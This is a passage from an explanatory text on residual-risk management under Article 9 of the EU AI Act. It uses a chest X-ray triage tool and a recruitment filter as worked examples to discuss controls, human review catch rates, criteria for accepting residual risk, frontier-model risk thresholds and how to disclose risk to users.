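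Dropping a function can remove a hazard completely. If the tool shows its flags only on the radiologists' reading list, the night-shift doctor in the reassurance scenario can't see whether an image was flagged, and so can't misread a missing flag. But ward doctors can then no longer act on a correct flag before a radiologist gets to the image.

Changing the data or the training suits errors that follow a pattern. If the tool misses collapses on images from portable scanners, the provider can add more of those images to the training set. The provider then has to repeat all its tests, because retraining can also change results on images the tool previously handled correctly. In recruitment, removing one piece of information often achieves little. A filter that is no longer given applicants' schools may still infer them from the applicants' wording.

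The provider can also move the decision threshold without retraining the model. The X-ray tool scores each image and flags those above the threshold. With a lower threshold, the tool catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms.

Finally, designers can let the system abstain. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks ultrasound images for eight abnormalities. For two of them, which concern organs on the wrong side of the body, it can answer "Can't be Analyzed", but for the other six it always gives a verdict. Abstaining would also help the X-ray tool when it can't read a scanner's image format. Such an image currently stays unflagged and looks the same as one the tool has checked. If the tool marked it as unread and moved it up the queue, the hospital would discover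 the fault on the first day.

Protective measures act outside the model. An output filter is a second program that blocks certain answers, such as drug doses from a customer-service chatbot. A limit on action might let an AI agent prepare a payment but not send it. Human review puts a person between the output and its effect. It counts as a safeguard if, for example, hiring software holds each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application, whereas advice in the manual to check applications is only information.

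### Whether fine-tuning counts as inherent design

A short cord on a kettle reduces risk every time someone uses it, but fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples to change how a model behaves, doesn't work every time. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot to stop recommending drug doses, and the rate of such replies falls from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 100,000. Over ten million conversations, the chatbot would still recommend a dose about 100 times, down from 10,000.

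There are good reasons to call fine-tuning a design measure. It changes the model itself instead of adding a separate part that somebody could switch off, and it works without anyone having to remember to do anything. It also fits the wording of Article 9(5)(a), which covers reducing risks as well as eliminating them.

But engineers put design first because it can eliminate a hazard, and here the hazard has only become rarer. The model may still be able to recommend doses, and an unusually worded question may lead it to do so. Later training for another purpose may weaken the effect. The developer also knows the new rate only from tests. By the 3/n rule, it needs about 300,000 test conversations with no dose recommended to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Even then, the result holds only if real users ask similar questions, and people trying to get around the restriction will not.

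Fine-tuning is probably best classified as design, credited only with the risk reduction that the developer has measured, and backed up by a filter. By contrast, a chatbot that can only choose among fifty replies written by pharmacists can't recommend a dose that none of them contains, whatever the user types. It is therefore inherently safe in the same sense as the 40-degree kettle.

### The X-ray tool after two controls

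The effect of a lower threshold is statistical too, but the provider can measure it on archived images. Suppose the provider lowers the X-ray tool's threshold to flag 98% of collapsed lungs instead of 95%. Of the hospital's 1,000 cases a year, the tool now misses 20 instead of 50. If the chance of harm from each miss (P2) stays at 4%, serious harms fall from 2 to 0.8 a year.

The provider then adds a protective measure that moves any image to the front of the queue once it has waited a set time. The tool misses as many collapses as before, but radiologists find them sooner. If this halves P2 to 2%, 0.4 harms a year remain, or two every five years.

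| Controls | Missed collapsed lungs a year | P2 | Serious harms a year | False flags a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4% | 2 | 4,950 |
| Lower threshold | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 9,900 |
| Cap on waiting time | 50 | 2% | 1 | 4,950 |
| Both | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 9,900 |

The calculation assumes that the 20 collapses the tool still misses are as dangerous as the original 50, which may not be true. The tool gave these 20 images the lowest scores, perhaps because the collapses are small and seldom get worse. Or they could be unusual collapses that ward staff also overlook, in which case P2 would be higher than 2%. A radiologist could probably tell which by looking through the missed images.

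### Risks that controls create

The lower threshold doubles the false flags, because the tool now flags 10% of the 99,000 images without a collapsed lung instead of 5%. For each additional collapsed lung it catches, the tool raises 165 more false flags. The urgent queue grows from 5,900 images a year to 10,880, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 16% to 9%.

The 0.4 harms a year cover only patients whose collapse the tool misses. The 980 patients whom it flags correctly now wait behind many more false alarms. If the longer wait raised each one's chance of serious harm by 0.12 percentage points, it would cause about 1.2 additional harms a year and cancel the whole gain from the lower threshold. The provider therefore needs to estimate the harm from longer waits before it can say that the change made the tool safer.

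Patients with other urgent conditions may also wait longer. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) modelled how much time AI triage tools save for patients who have the condition the tool looks for. Mastrianni and colleagues of the US Food and Drug Administration later added patients who don't have that condition. They modelled a department in which one radiologist takes 30 minutes to read each brain scan and is busy 80% of the time. An AI tool flags strokes caused by a blocked artery. No tool looks for bleeding between the brain and the skull, which is also urgent.

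As the researchers loosened its threshold, the tool saved patients with a blocked artery more time, until it was flagging about 20% of the scans without a blockage. At that point, it delayed patients with bleeding by less than about 15 minutes. Loosening the threshold further reduced the time saved, because false alarms filled the urgent queue, and increased the delay for patients with bleeding to about 50 minutes.

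The X-ray tool's 10% is below that peak, but the peak's position probably depends on how busy the department is and how common the condition is, so the provider would have to model its own hospitals. Like the Hamburg simulation, the model estimates only waiting times.

A department that buys a second tool for the neglected condition still has to decide how to prioritize the scans its tools flag. Mastrianni and colleagues compared putting all flagged scans in one urgent queue with ranking them by how urgent the suspected condition is. Ranking generally saved more time for the most urgent patients but led to longer delays for others whose conditions were also time-sensitive.

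A control can also pass its own test and still weaken another control or create a new disadvantage. Radiologists who find that 91% of flags are false may stop hurrying when they see a flag. A recruitment system that abstains on unfamiliar CVs may abstain most often on applicants educated abroad. If their applications then go to a slower manual pile, a measure against unfair scores has disadvantaged the same group in another way. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact when applied together.

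### How often human review catches AI errors

Providers often name human review as the safeguard against remaining errors. The Act requires them to make human oversight of high-risk systems possible, even if it does little good. The risk estimate depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which several recent experiments have measured.

PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

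Training doesn't fully protect users from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. No group worked without AI, so the gap includes both physicians misled by bad advice and those who merely lost the help of good advice.

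A tool can improve doctors' work even when they often miss its mistakes. Morisset and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the ultrasound software, had 13 US physicians read 750 images with and without it. When the software missed an abnormality, the physicians went along with it 70% of the time. Yet the share of abnormalities they found rose from 54.2% without the software to 88.5% with it, because the software missed far fewer than they did on their own. The study therefore supports the claim that doctors do better with the tool, but not that they can be relied on to catch its mistakes.

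Reviewers also seem better at dismissing false alarms than at finding what the AI missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either an AI system or another radiologist. Across 1,760 readings, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but added 55 of their own. They caught a cancer in 20 of the 52 readings (38%) in which the first reader had missed one, but dismissed 13 that the first reader had correctly marked, for a net gain of seven.

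The radiologists' odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. The difference arose mainly because they rejected more of the AI's false alarms. This does little to reassure the provider of the X-ray tool, because the injuries in its delay scenario come from misses.

Human review can also fail to correct biased recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 kinds of job, with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants who worked without AI, or with a neutral AI, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Those who worked with a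 biased AI mirrored its bias.

The European Commission ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). In interviews and workshops, participants often put the company's interests before fairness, and better vigilance alone would not change that.

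Designers can make review more effective, but not every change that reviewers like makes them more accurate. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, half saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so an error that all of them share could still get a green light. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers corrected errors about 40% more often when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people checking an AI agent's work find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

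A provider that counts human review as a control should therefore use a measured catch rate in its risk estimate. Suppose the X-ray provider considers having a radiographer glance through the unflagged images. If she caught 38% of the missed collapses, as the second readers did with missed cancers, the 20 misses would fall to about 12, and the harms would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 a year. If the provider instead assumed that a trained professional catches 95%, it would record 0.02 harms a year, about a twelfth of the estimate based on the measured rate.

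Even 38% may be optimistic. More than a fifth of the drafts in the message experiment contained an error, and a third of the ultrasound images showed an abnormality. The radiographer would find only one missed collapse in about 4,500 unflagged images, and few people stay alert through that many normal ones. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires objective evidence to verify a control, and the provider could obtain it by planting archived images of collapsed lungs in a test hospital's list and counting how many she finds. Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions, though the planted images would have to be rare enough to keep the task realistic. Until it has that count, the provider should leave the estimate at 0.4 and not assume that the radiographer will catch any missed collapses.

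## When residual risk is acceptable

Even with a lower threshold and a cap on waiting time, the X-ray tool causes an estimated 0.4 serious harms a year at one hospital because it misses some collapsed lungs. This residual risk becomes an accepted risk once somebody decides to live with it, but that decision can be a bad one. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or alternatives. A hospital that buys the tool without hearing about the missed collapses has accepted the risk, but nobody has shown that the risk is acceptable.

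The estimate of 0.4 also covers only the risks the provider has found. If the tool can't read one make of scanner and nobody has noticed, the fault harms patients without appearing in the risk management file. A careful provider therefore keeps its known risks some way below its limit.

### Each hazard and the total

Article 9(5) requires both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. Suppose that, for a hospital of this size, the provider's criteria allow up to 0.5 serious harms a year from any one hazard and 1 from the whole system.

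| Hazard | Serious harms a year | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses a collapsed lung | 0.4 | 0.5 | Pass |
| False alarms delay patients with other urgent conditions | 0.3 | 0.5 | Pass |
| A doctor takes a missing flag for a clean result | 0.3 | 0.5 | Pass |
| A transfer fault keeps images from the tool | 0.2 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Whole system | 1.2 | 1 | Fail |

A system can fail the test of total risk even when each of its hazards passes individually. Testing the total also prevents a provider from passing by splitting up a hazard. A provider could list a hazard that causes 0.8 harms a year as two hazards, one for day shifts and one for night shifts, and each would pass at 0.4, but the total would not change.

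The four rows can be added together because they all count serious injuries. If a recruitment filter rejects some applicants unfairly and leaks the data of others, the two harms have no common unit, so the provider can't add them and has to judge the overall risk by argument. The CEN-CENELEC draft has separate clauses on setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk.

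*System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, which then coordinated European aviation rules, explains how regulators derived a limit for each catastrophic failure from an acceptable total accident rate. Aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so the regulators allowed one such accident per ten million hours. Nobody could check that total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed "arbitrarily" that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent safe flight and landing. They divided the total equally among these, which limited each condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the intended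 accident rate.

### Six criteria

The double test requires an acceptable result but doesn't define "acceptable". Engineers and lawyers use several rules to decide when a provider may stop reducing a risk.

| Criterion | The provider may stop when |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | the burden of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes |
| As far as possible | no further measure would reduce the risk, whatever the cost |
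| As far as technically feasible | engineers know of no workable design that would reduce the risk further |
| Benefit outweighs risk | the system does more good than the remaining harm |
| No worse than before | the system does no more harm than the practice it replaces |
| Fixed limit | the risk is below a set number |

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British safety law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, cite a 1949 English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, for its test of gross disproportion. Every provider has to stop reducing risk at some point, and ALARP gives a reason for stopping that still favours safety, because a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is still required. The accepted disproportion can also grow with the risk, so a provider whose system might kill thousands has to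 spend far more to remove each unit of risk than one whose system might sprain wrists. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI because some of its possible harms are rare but extreme. However, applying the test requires someone to put a monetary value on injuries.

A rule that requires risk to be reduced "as far as possible" leaves cost out. This matters because the company that calculates the cost of safety measures also pays for them, so it is likely to resolve doubts in its own favour. But another measure is almost always possible, so the rule gives no clear place to stop. "As far as technically feasible" also leaves cost out, but it gives engineers a clearer stopping point because they can usually say whether a working technique exists. The phrase makes sense only if the system must still serve its intended purpose. Otherwise, it could require a manufacturer to switch off a risky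 function, or to limit a kettle to 40 °C so that it no longer boils water, since both are technically feasible.

One way to decide whether a residual risk is acceptable is to weigh it against the system's benefits. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino note, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths, but it would also remove most of the value of driving. The criterion can also be strict. If a system does little good, even a small residual risk may be too much, however carefully its provider designed it.

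Comparing a system with the practice it replaces takes into account the consequences of refusing the system. For example, patients may be left in a queue where they were already waiting too long. But the comparison sets a low standard where the old practice was bad, and it does not require a provider to make an easy improvement once its system is as good as the old practice.

A fixed limit treats all providers alike, and outsiders can check it. Aviation shows that the approach can work, and the EU's aviation safety agency has planned the same one-in-a-billion limit for electric aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. But even aviation regulators don't rely on the number alone. Under the US rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must never result from a single fault.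 The rule also generally requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden faults "as far as practical". According to the JAA guidance, its methods don't apply directly to software, because nobody can tell how many errors remain after testing. An AI provider that adopted the billion-hour figure would therefore be taking it from a method that the JAA did not consider suitable for software.

### The X-ray tool's remaining 0.4 harms

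Suppose the provider's engineers know of no way to improve the tool without making it worse at its job. The provider could pay outside radiologists €20 an image to check the 89,120 unflagged images for collapsed lungs, which would cost about €1.8 million a year. If the radiologists caught half of the misses in time, they would prevent 0.2 serious harms a year, at a cost of about €9 million per harm prevented. Suppose also that the tool prevents three serious harms a year among the patients it flags, even after allowing for the false alarms ahead of them.

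| Criterion | Are 0.4 harms a year acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Probably | €9 million per harm prevented is arguably grossly disproportionate |
| As far as possible | No | The extra check would halve the harm |
| As far as technically feasible | Yes | No workable design change is left |
| Benefit outweighs risk | Yes | The tool prevents three harms |
| No worse than before | Depends on the comparison | Fewer patients come to harm overall, but the missed patients are worse off |
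| Fixed limit of 1 harm per million images | No | The rate is 4 per million |

All six verdicts rest on the same estimate, so better data wouldn't settle the disagreement. Some verdicts would change with facts unrelated to the patients. If the extra check cost €1 an image, each harm prevented would cost about €450,000, and the provider would struggle to argue that this was grossly disproportionate. If the authority had chosen a limit of 1 harm per 100,000 images, the tool would pass.

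The table covers only one of the four hazards. Across all four, the tool causes 1.2 harms a year and prevents three, so it still does more good than harm, but it exceeds the provider's own limit for the total.

### People who bear the risk without the benefit

The tool has a 98% chance of flagging a patient with a collapsed lung. On these figures it improves her prospects, so it seems fair to expose her to the small risk of a miss. But the tool can only push a patient with pneumonia back in the queue, so the 0.3 harms a year from such delays fall on people who had no chance of benefiting.

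Comparing three harms prevented with 1.2 caused hides this difference. Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a risk is acceptable depends on its size and also on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. Their paper is about robots that keep learning in use, but the argument applies to any system whose buyers are not the people it might harm. An employer that installs a recruitment filter saves time, while applicants educated abroad may lose interviews. If the employer's savings count as a benefit, a large enough saving could outweigh any number of lost interviews. A requirement to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible" protects these applicants better because it does not count the savings.

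Providers can reduce the problem by applying their criteria to each affected group as well as to the average. Article 9(9) supports this to a small extent by requiring them to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. But a rule that no group may be worse off would be too strict, because almost any change to a queue makes somebody wait longer. The X-ray provider could instead look for a setting at which patients with other urgent conditions wait no longer than before, and accept a smaller gain for those with collapsed lungs.

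### From "as far as possible" to "as far as technically feasible"

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino show that this wording closely followed EU medical-device law but left out that law's definition of the phrase, under which a manufacturer need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the ratio of benefit to risk.

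They expected trouble because the Commission had insisted on a narrow reading before. In 2010 it objected that ISO 14971 treated "as far as possible" like ALARP. The 2012 European edition then stated that manufacturers had to reduce all risks regardless of economic considerations. The industry group for device certification bodies reported uncertainty about how far manufacturers had to go. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document, so the ban on considering cost had apparently encouraged firms to hide that they were doing so.

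Both of the EU's lawmaking bodies then tried to soften the proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to limit Article 9 to the risks "most likely to occur" and to those that a provider could reasonably mitigate through design or information. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed the wording "as far as technically feasible". It also wanted residual risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with advice from experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. Providers would have to weigh measures against the system's potential benefits.

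The final text, as reproduced in AI Act Explorer, combines the Parliament's "technically feasible" with the Council's limit to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate. Article 9(5) omits the outside stakeholders, the potential benefits and the word "reasonably" before "judged". The 2026 amendments postponed the duty but did not change this paragraph, judging by the September 2026 copy in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

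### Whether cost may count

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 9(5) as a form of ALARP, so that a provider may stop reducing risk when further measures would be grossly disproportionate. He treats "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP. The Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices, so his reading needs support from elsewhere in the Act.

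The AI Act gives some support for judging residual risk by what is reasonable. Article 9 asks for "appropriate and targeted" measures and "an appropriate balance" in implementing them, and the Act lists support for innovation among its aims. But the paragraph on design mentions only technical limits, and lawmakers left out the Parliament's explicit references to reasonableness and benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if read together with the reasonableness wording around it, and the final Act omits part of that wording. No court can have ruled on this under Article 9, which does not apply yet.

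Separating the duty to reduce a risk from the judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable resolves much of the dispute. A provider can reasonably consider cost when choosing between two equally effective measures, or when deciding whether an additional safeguard is "appropriate". Cost is a much weaker reason for calling the remaining risk acceptable, because a patient's injury is no less serious when preventing it would have been expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that, under medical-device law, a device's remaining risk can be judged unacceptable even after its maker has reduced every risk as far as possible.

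Cost may still matter indirectly. International guidance on ISO 14971 accepts that a safety measure can make a device so expensive that nobody can get it, but warns against using this to excuse unnecessary risk. If the €1.8 million check led hospitals to abandon the X-ray tool, the three harms the tool prevents each year would return. A provider that relies on this argument should have to show that hospitals would abandon the tool, not just that its own profit margin would fall.

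### Who judges

Gasiola and colleagues observe that the Act leaves part of the concrete risk assessment to providers and deployers because its own criteria are often abstract. The CEN-CENELEC draft sets no acceptable level of risk and makes the provider's management responsible for the policy for setting criteria. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), in most cases the provider may also assess its own conformity with the Act. A recruitment vendor can therefore choose the risk limit, measure the risk and declare that its system meets the limit.

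Critics object that this lets firms judge for themselves whether their residual risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They criticize the company for doing this to keep up with OpenAI, though they accept that its earlier level may have been too cautious for the public good.

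Defenders of the system can cite the requirement that providers take the state of the art into account, which means a provider can hardly accept a risk that its competitors routinely remove. Teichmann adds that the limit tightens over time, since a bias that nobody can remove today may be acceptable but stops being so once a technique for removing it becomes established. However, the draft defines the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", so an industry in which every firm is equally lax would meet the standard.

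Outside assessors provide another check, at least for products such as the X-ray tool. Punzi and colleagues say a provider should be able to explain how it defines acceptable residual risk and why it considers each risk, and the total risk, acceptable. An assessor can spot a missing or incoherent explanation. But without a public limit, the assessor has little basis for rejecting a coherent explanation that is too lenient.

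Authorities can go further, because Article 82 lets them act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This seems the best reply to the objection, since the provider's own criteria don't bind the authority. But the authority acts only after release, and only if it learns of the problem. Courts usually act even later. In negligence cases, common-law courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on the activity's usefulness, so a provider with lax criteria risks having to pay damages. That risk is a weak deterrent if the victims are job applicants who never learn that a system rejected them. On the whole, these replies answer the objection fairly well for the X-ray tool but poorly for the recruitment filter, which usually has no outside assessor either.

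Another option is for a public authority, rather than the provider, to set the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the authority fixes the permitted probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Statistical tools then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to the model's inner workings. This separates the decision about how much risk is acceptable from the measurement of that risk. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were within 1% of it.

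But the tools measure how often small random changes to an input lead to a wrong output, which is an error rate, not a likelihood of harm. The method also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always do so.

Standards bodies could set the limits instead, but their authority to do so is disputed. The European Ombudsman has noted that CEN and CENELEC must make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones. Her inquiry followed a complaint that the public cannot see the agendas, minutes or membership of the committee that drafts the AI standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that such bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. They would like regulators to issue detailed guidance, with input from the people affected.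 The draft standard sets no level of acceptable risk, which avoids the problem of legitimacy but leaves the decision to the provider.

### Risk thresholds for the most capable models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also set their own limits, mostly on capability. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a source of risk. They argue for risk estimates that a developer or regulator can compare with a threshold, such as a maximum probability that AI-assisted attacks cause more than a set amount of damage in a year.

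A risk threshold would state openly how much risk a developer is willing to tolerate, which is a value judgement. A developer that sets a capability threshold has made the same judgement, but outsiders can't see the level of risk it chose and may not be able to work it out. If the developer stated a probability of harm, they could compare the model's risk with that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

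Showing that a model meets the threshold is difficult. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The developer and its critics can then disagree about whether the model complies, both with some justification. Evidence about safeguards is also unstable. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time.

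Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can be used together. A regulator could publicly set the level of tolerable risk, and developers could use risk models to estimate the capability level at which a system would exceed it, choosing the cautious end of the range. They would then test for that capability, which they can measure. Murray and colleagues' method, which links benchmark scores to estimates of damage, is a step towards this, but its current estimates are too rough to base a release decision on.

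The regulator would also have to divide the total tolerable risk among models, as aviation divided it among failure conditions by assuming there were 100. If the public will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year from all models together, and 20 models are about equally dangerous, each can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing one. A developer that sets its threshold alone has no reason to account for the risk from the other 19 models.

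Most of the criteria are also harder to satisfy here than for the X-ray tool. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic may never have used the model, and they can't refuse the risk. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, and that people must be able to revise the judgement later. A hospital can switch off an X-ray tool that turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but a developer can't take back a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, after publishing them. The developer therefore has good reason to apply a stricter limit before release.

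## Telling users about the residual risk

After the provider of the X-ray tool has judged the remaining risk acceptable, it still has to finish the instructions for use. These might include the sentences "Do not treat a missing flag as a normal result" and "The tool misses about 2 in 100 collapsed lungs." The first is an instruction to doctors, which engineers call information for safety, and it is the last of the three kinds of risk control. The second is disclosure of residual risk, which describes the remaining danger so that the hospital can decide whether to buy the tool and how to work with it.

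ISO 14971 separates information for safety from the disclosure of residual risk because they belong to different stages. The provider writes information for safety during risk control and has to verify that it works, as with any other control. It discloses residual risk after the final evaluation, and the disclosure does not change the risk estimate. A provider that confused the two could treat a risk as controlled just because it had disclosed it.

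The difference between a warning's assumed and real effect can decide whether a system passes. The X-ray tool's four known hazards cause 1.2 serious harms a year, against a limit of 1. Of these, 0.3 a year occur because doctors take a missing flag for a clean result. If the provider assumes that a printed warning prevents 90% of that 0.3, the total falls to 0.93 and the tool passes. If the warning really prevents only 40%, the total is 1.08 and the tool fails.

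Under the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers could not attribute any risk reduction to the information they gave users, including warnings. The reasoning was that EU law required manufacturers to inform users of residual risks, and disclosing a risk that remains after every control does not reduce it. That is true of disclosures, but warnings can prevent injuries, as when a label keeps a metal device out of an MRI room.

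The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 largely settled the matter. It lists information for safety among the risk measures and, in a separate sentence, requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks. The current European edition of ISO 14971 no longer contains the ban. But the regulators had reason to be suspicious, because a warning takes almost no effort to write, and a provider that could claim credit for one without evidence would have little reason to try anything harder.

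Disclosure can also prevent harm. A radiologist who learns that the tool misses more collapses on images from portable scanners may open those images first. The provider still shouldn't count this as a reduction in risk, since each hospital will respond differently. To count it, the provider can turn the disclosure into an instruction ("Read portable images first") and test whether hospitals follow it.

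### The deleted sentence

Under the Commission's 2021 draft of Article 9, residual risks "shall be communicated to the user", which then meant the organisation now called the deployer. The final Article 9(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, omits this sentence and refers to the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, to training. A provider's disclosure duties therefore depend on the minimum contents of the instructions for use, which are listed in the European Commission's *Article 13*.

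| Article 13(3) | Required content | Condition | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Provider's identity and contact details | – | An address for reporting a missed collapse |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | – | Sorting the reading queue for adults |
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | – | The miss rate, and the scanners that raise it |
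| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances of use or misuse that may lead to risks | – | Ward doctors who see the flags before a radiologist reads the image |
| (b)(iv), (vii) | What the system can do to explain its output, and help in interpreting it | Where applicable | Most flags are false alarms |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific groups | When appropriate | Results for patients too ill to stand |
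| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, or other information on the data sets | When appropriate | Image formats the tool can read |
| (c) | Changes the provider planned in advance | If any | A scheduled retraining |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | – | How to find images the tool couldn't read |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | – | How often to check the link to the image archive |
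| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret logs | Where relevant | How to export each image's waiting time |

No item on this list explicitly requires the provider to state the likelihood or severity of a harm. The accuracy item covers errors, and the item on risks covers only the circumstances that may lead to them. On a literal reading, the provider could write that the tool misses 2 in 100 collapsed lungs and that delays may be dangerous, without mentioning its estimate of 0.4 serious harms a year. The 2021 draft contained both the item on circumstances, in Article 13, and the sentence that lawmakers later removed from Article 9. This suggests the removed sentence would have required something more.

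There are also arguments that the instructions must disclose the residual risk. The list of required information is a minimum, and Article 13(2) requires the information to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Information about a system's limits is arguably incomplete if it omits the known residual risk. VDE also treats telling users about acceptable residual risks in the instructions as part of the process. A provider would be wise to disclose its estimate, but an authority that wanted to penalise a provider for omitting it would have to rely on the word "complete", and the same provision also requires the information to be concise.

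Medical-device law requires the maker of the X-ray tool to disclose residual risks in the instructions, along with what doctors should tell patients about them. For a recruitment vendor, the only such disclosure rule is Article 13.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard prEN 18229-1 of May 2026, has a clause on instructions for use, but this part of the standard covers only logging, the automatic recording of events in a system. The clause adds to the last row of the table: if a harm would be irreversible, the hospital has to keep its logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause. Doctors may not recognise the damage from a late diagnosis until months afterwards. By then, a hospital that deletes its queue records every 30 days could no longer check how long the image waited, so the instructions would need to specify a longer retention period.

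### The same risk written twice

The provider of the X-ray tool could describe its accuracy in one line:

> 98% sensitive. Performance may be reduced on portable images.

Or it could write:

> The tool misses about 2 in 100 collapsed lungs overall, about 5 in 100 on images from portable scanners, and about 8 in 100 when the collapse is small. About 91 in 100 flags are false alarms. In a hospital that takes 100,000 chest images a year, 1,000 of which show a collapsed lung, about 20 collapses will go unflagged. The provider expects late treatment of these patients to cause about two serious injuries or deaths every five years. This estimate assumes that the cap on waiting time is switched on. There are no test results for patients who have had lung surgery.

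Both versions are accurate, but only the second lets a hospital check whether the provider's judgement applies to its own patients. A hospital that treats mostly people who can't stand might take all its chest images with portable scanners. The provider judged the risk acceptable based on an average of 20 misses per 1,000 collapsed lungs, but at this hospital the tool would miss 50. With the same 2% chance of harm from each miss, that makes one serious harm a year, twice the provider's limit for a single hazard.

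Users may also take "98% sensitive" to mean that 98% of flagged patients have a collapsed lung, when only 9% do (980 of 10,880). In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians were right 10% of the time when the information came as percentages, and 46% of the time when it came as counts of people.

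Counts help because they show how many people are healthy, so the provider has to state how many images it is counting and how many of them show a collapsed lung. The counts apply only where a similar share of images show a collapse. In a chest unit where that share is 5%, about a third of the flags would be correct. The format matters less for a single rate, since "2%" and "2 in 100" contain the same information and neither needs any calculation.

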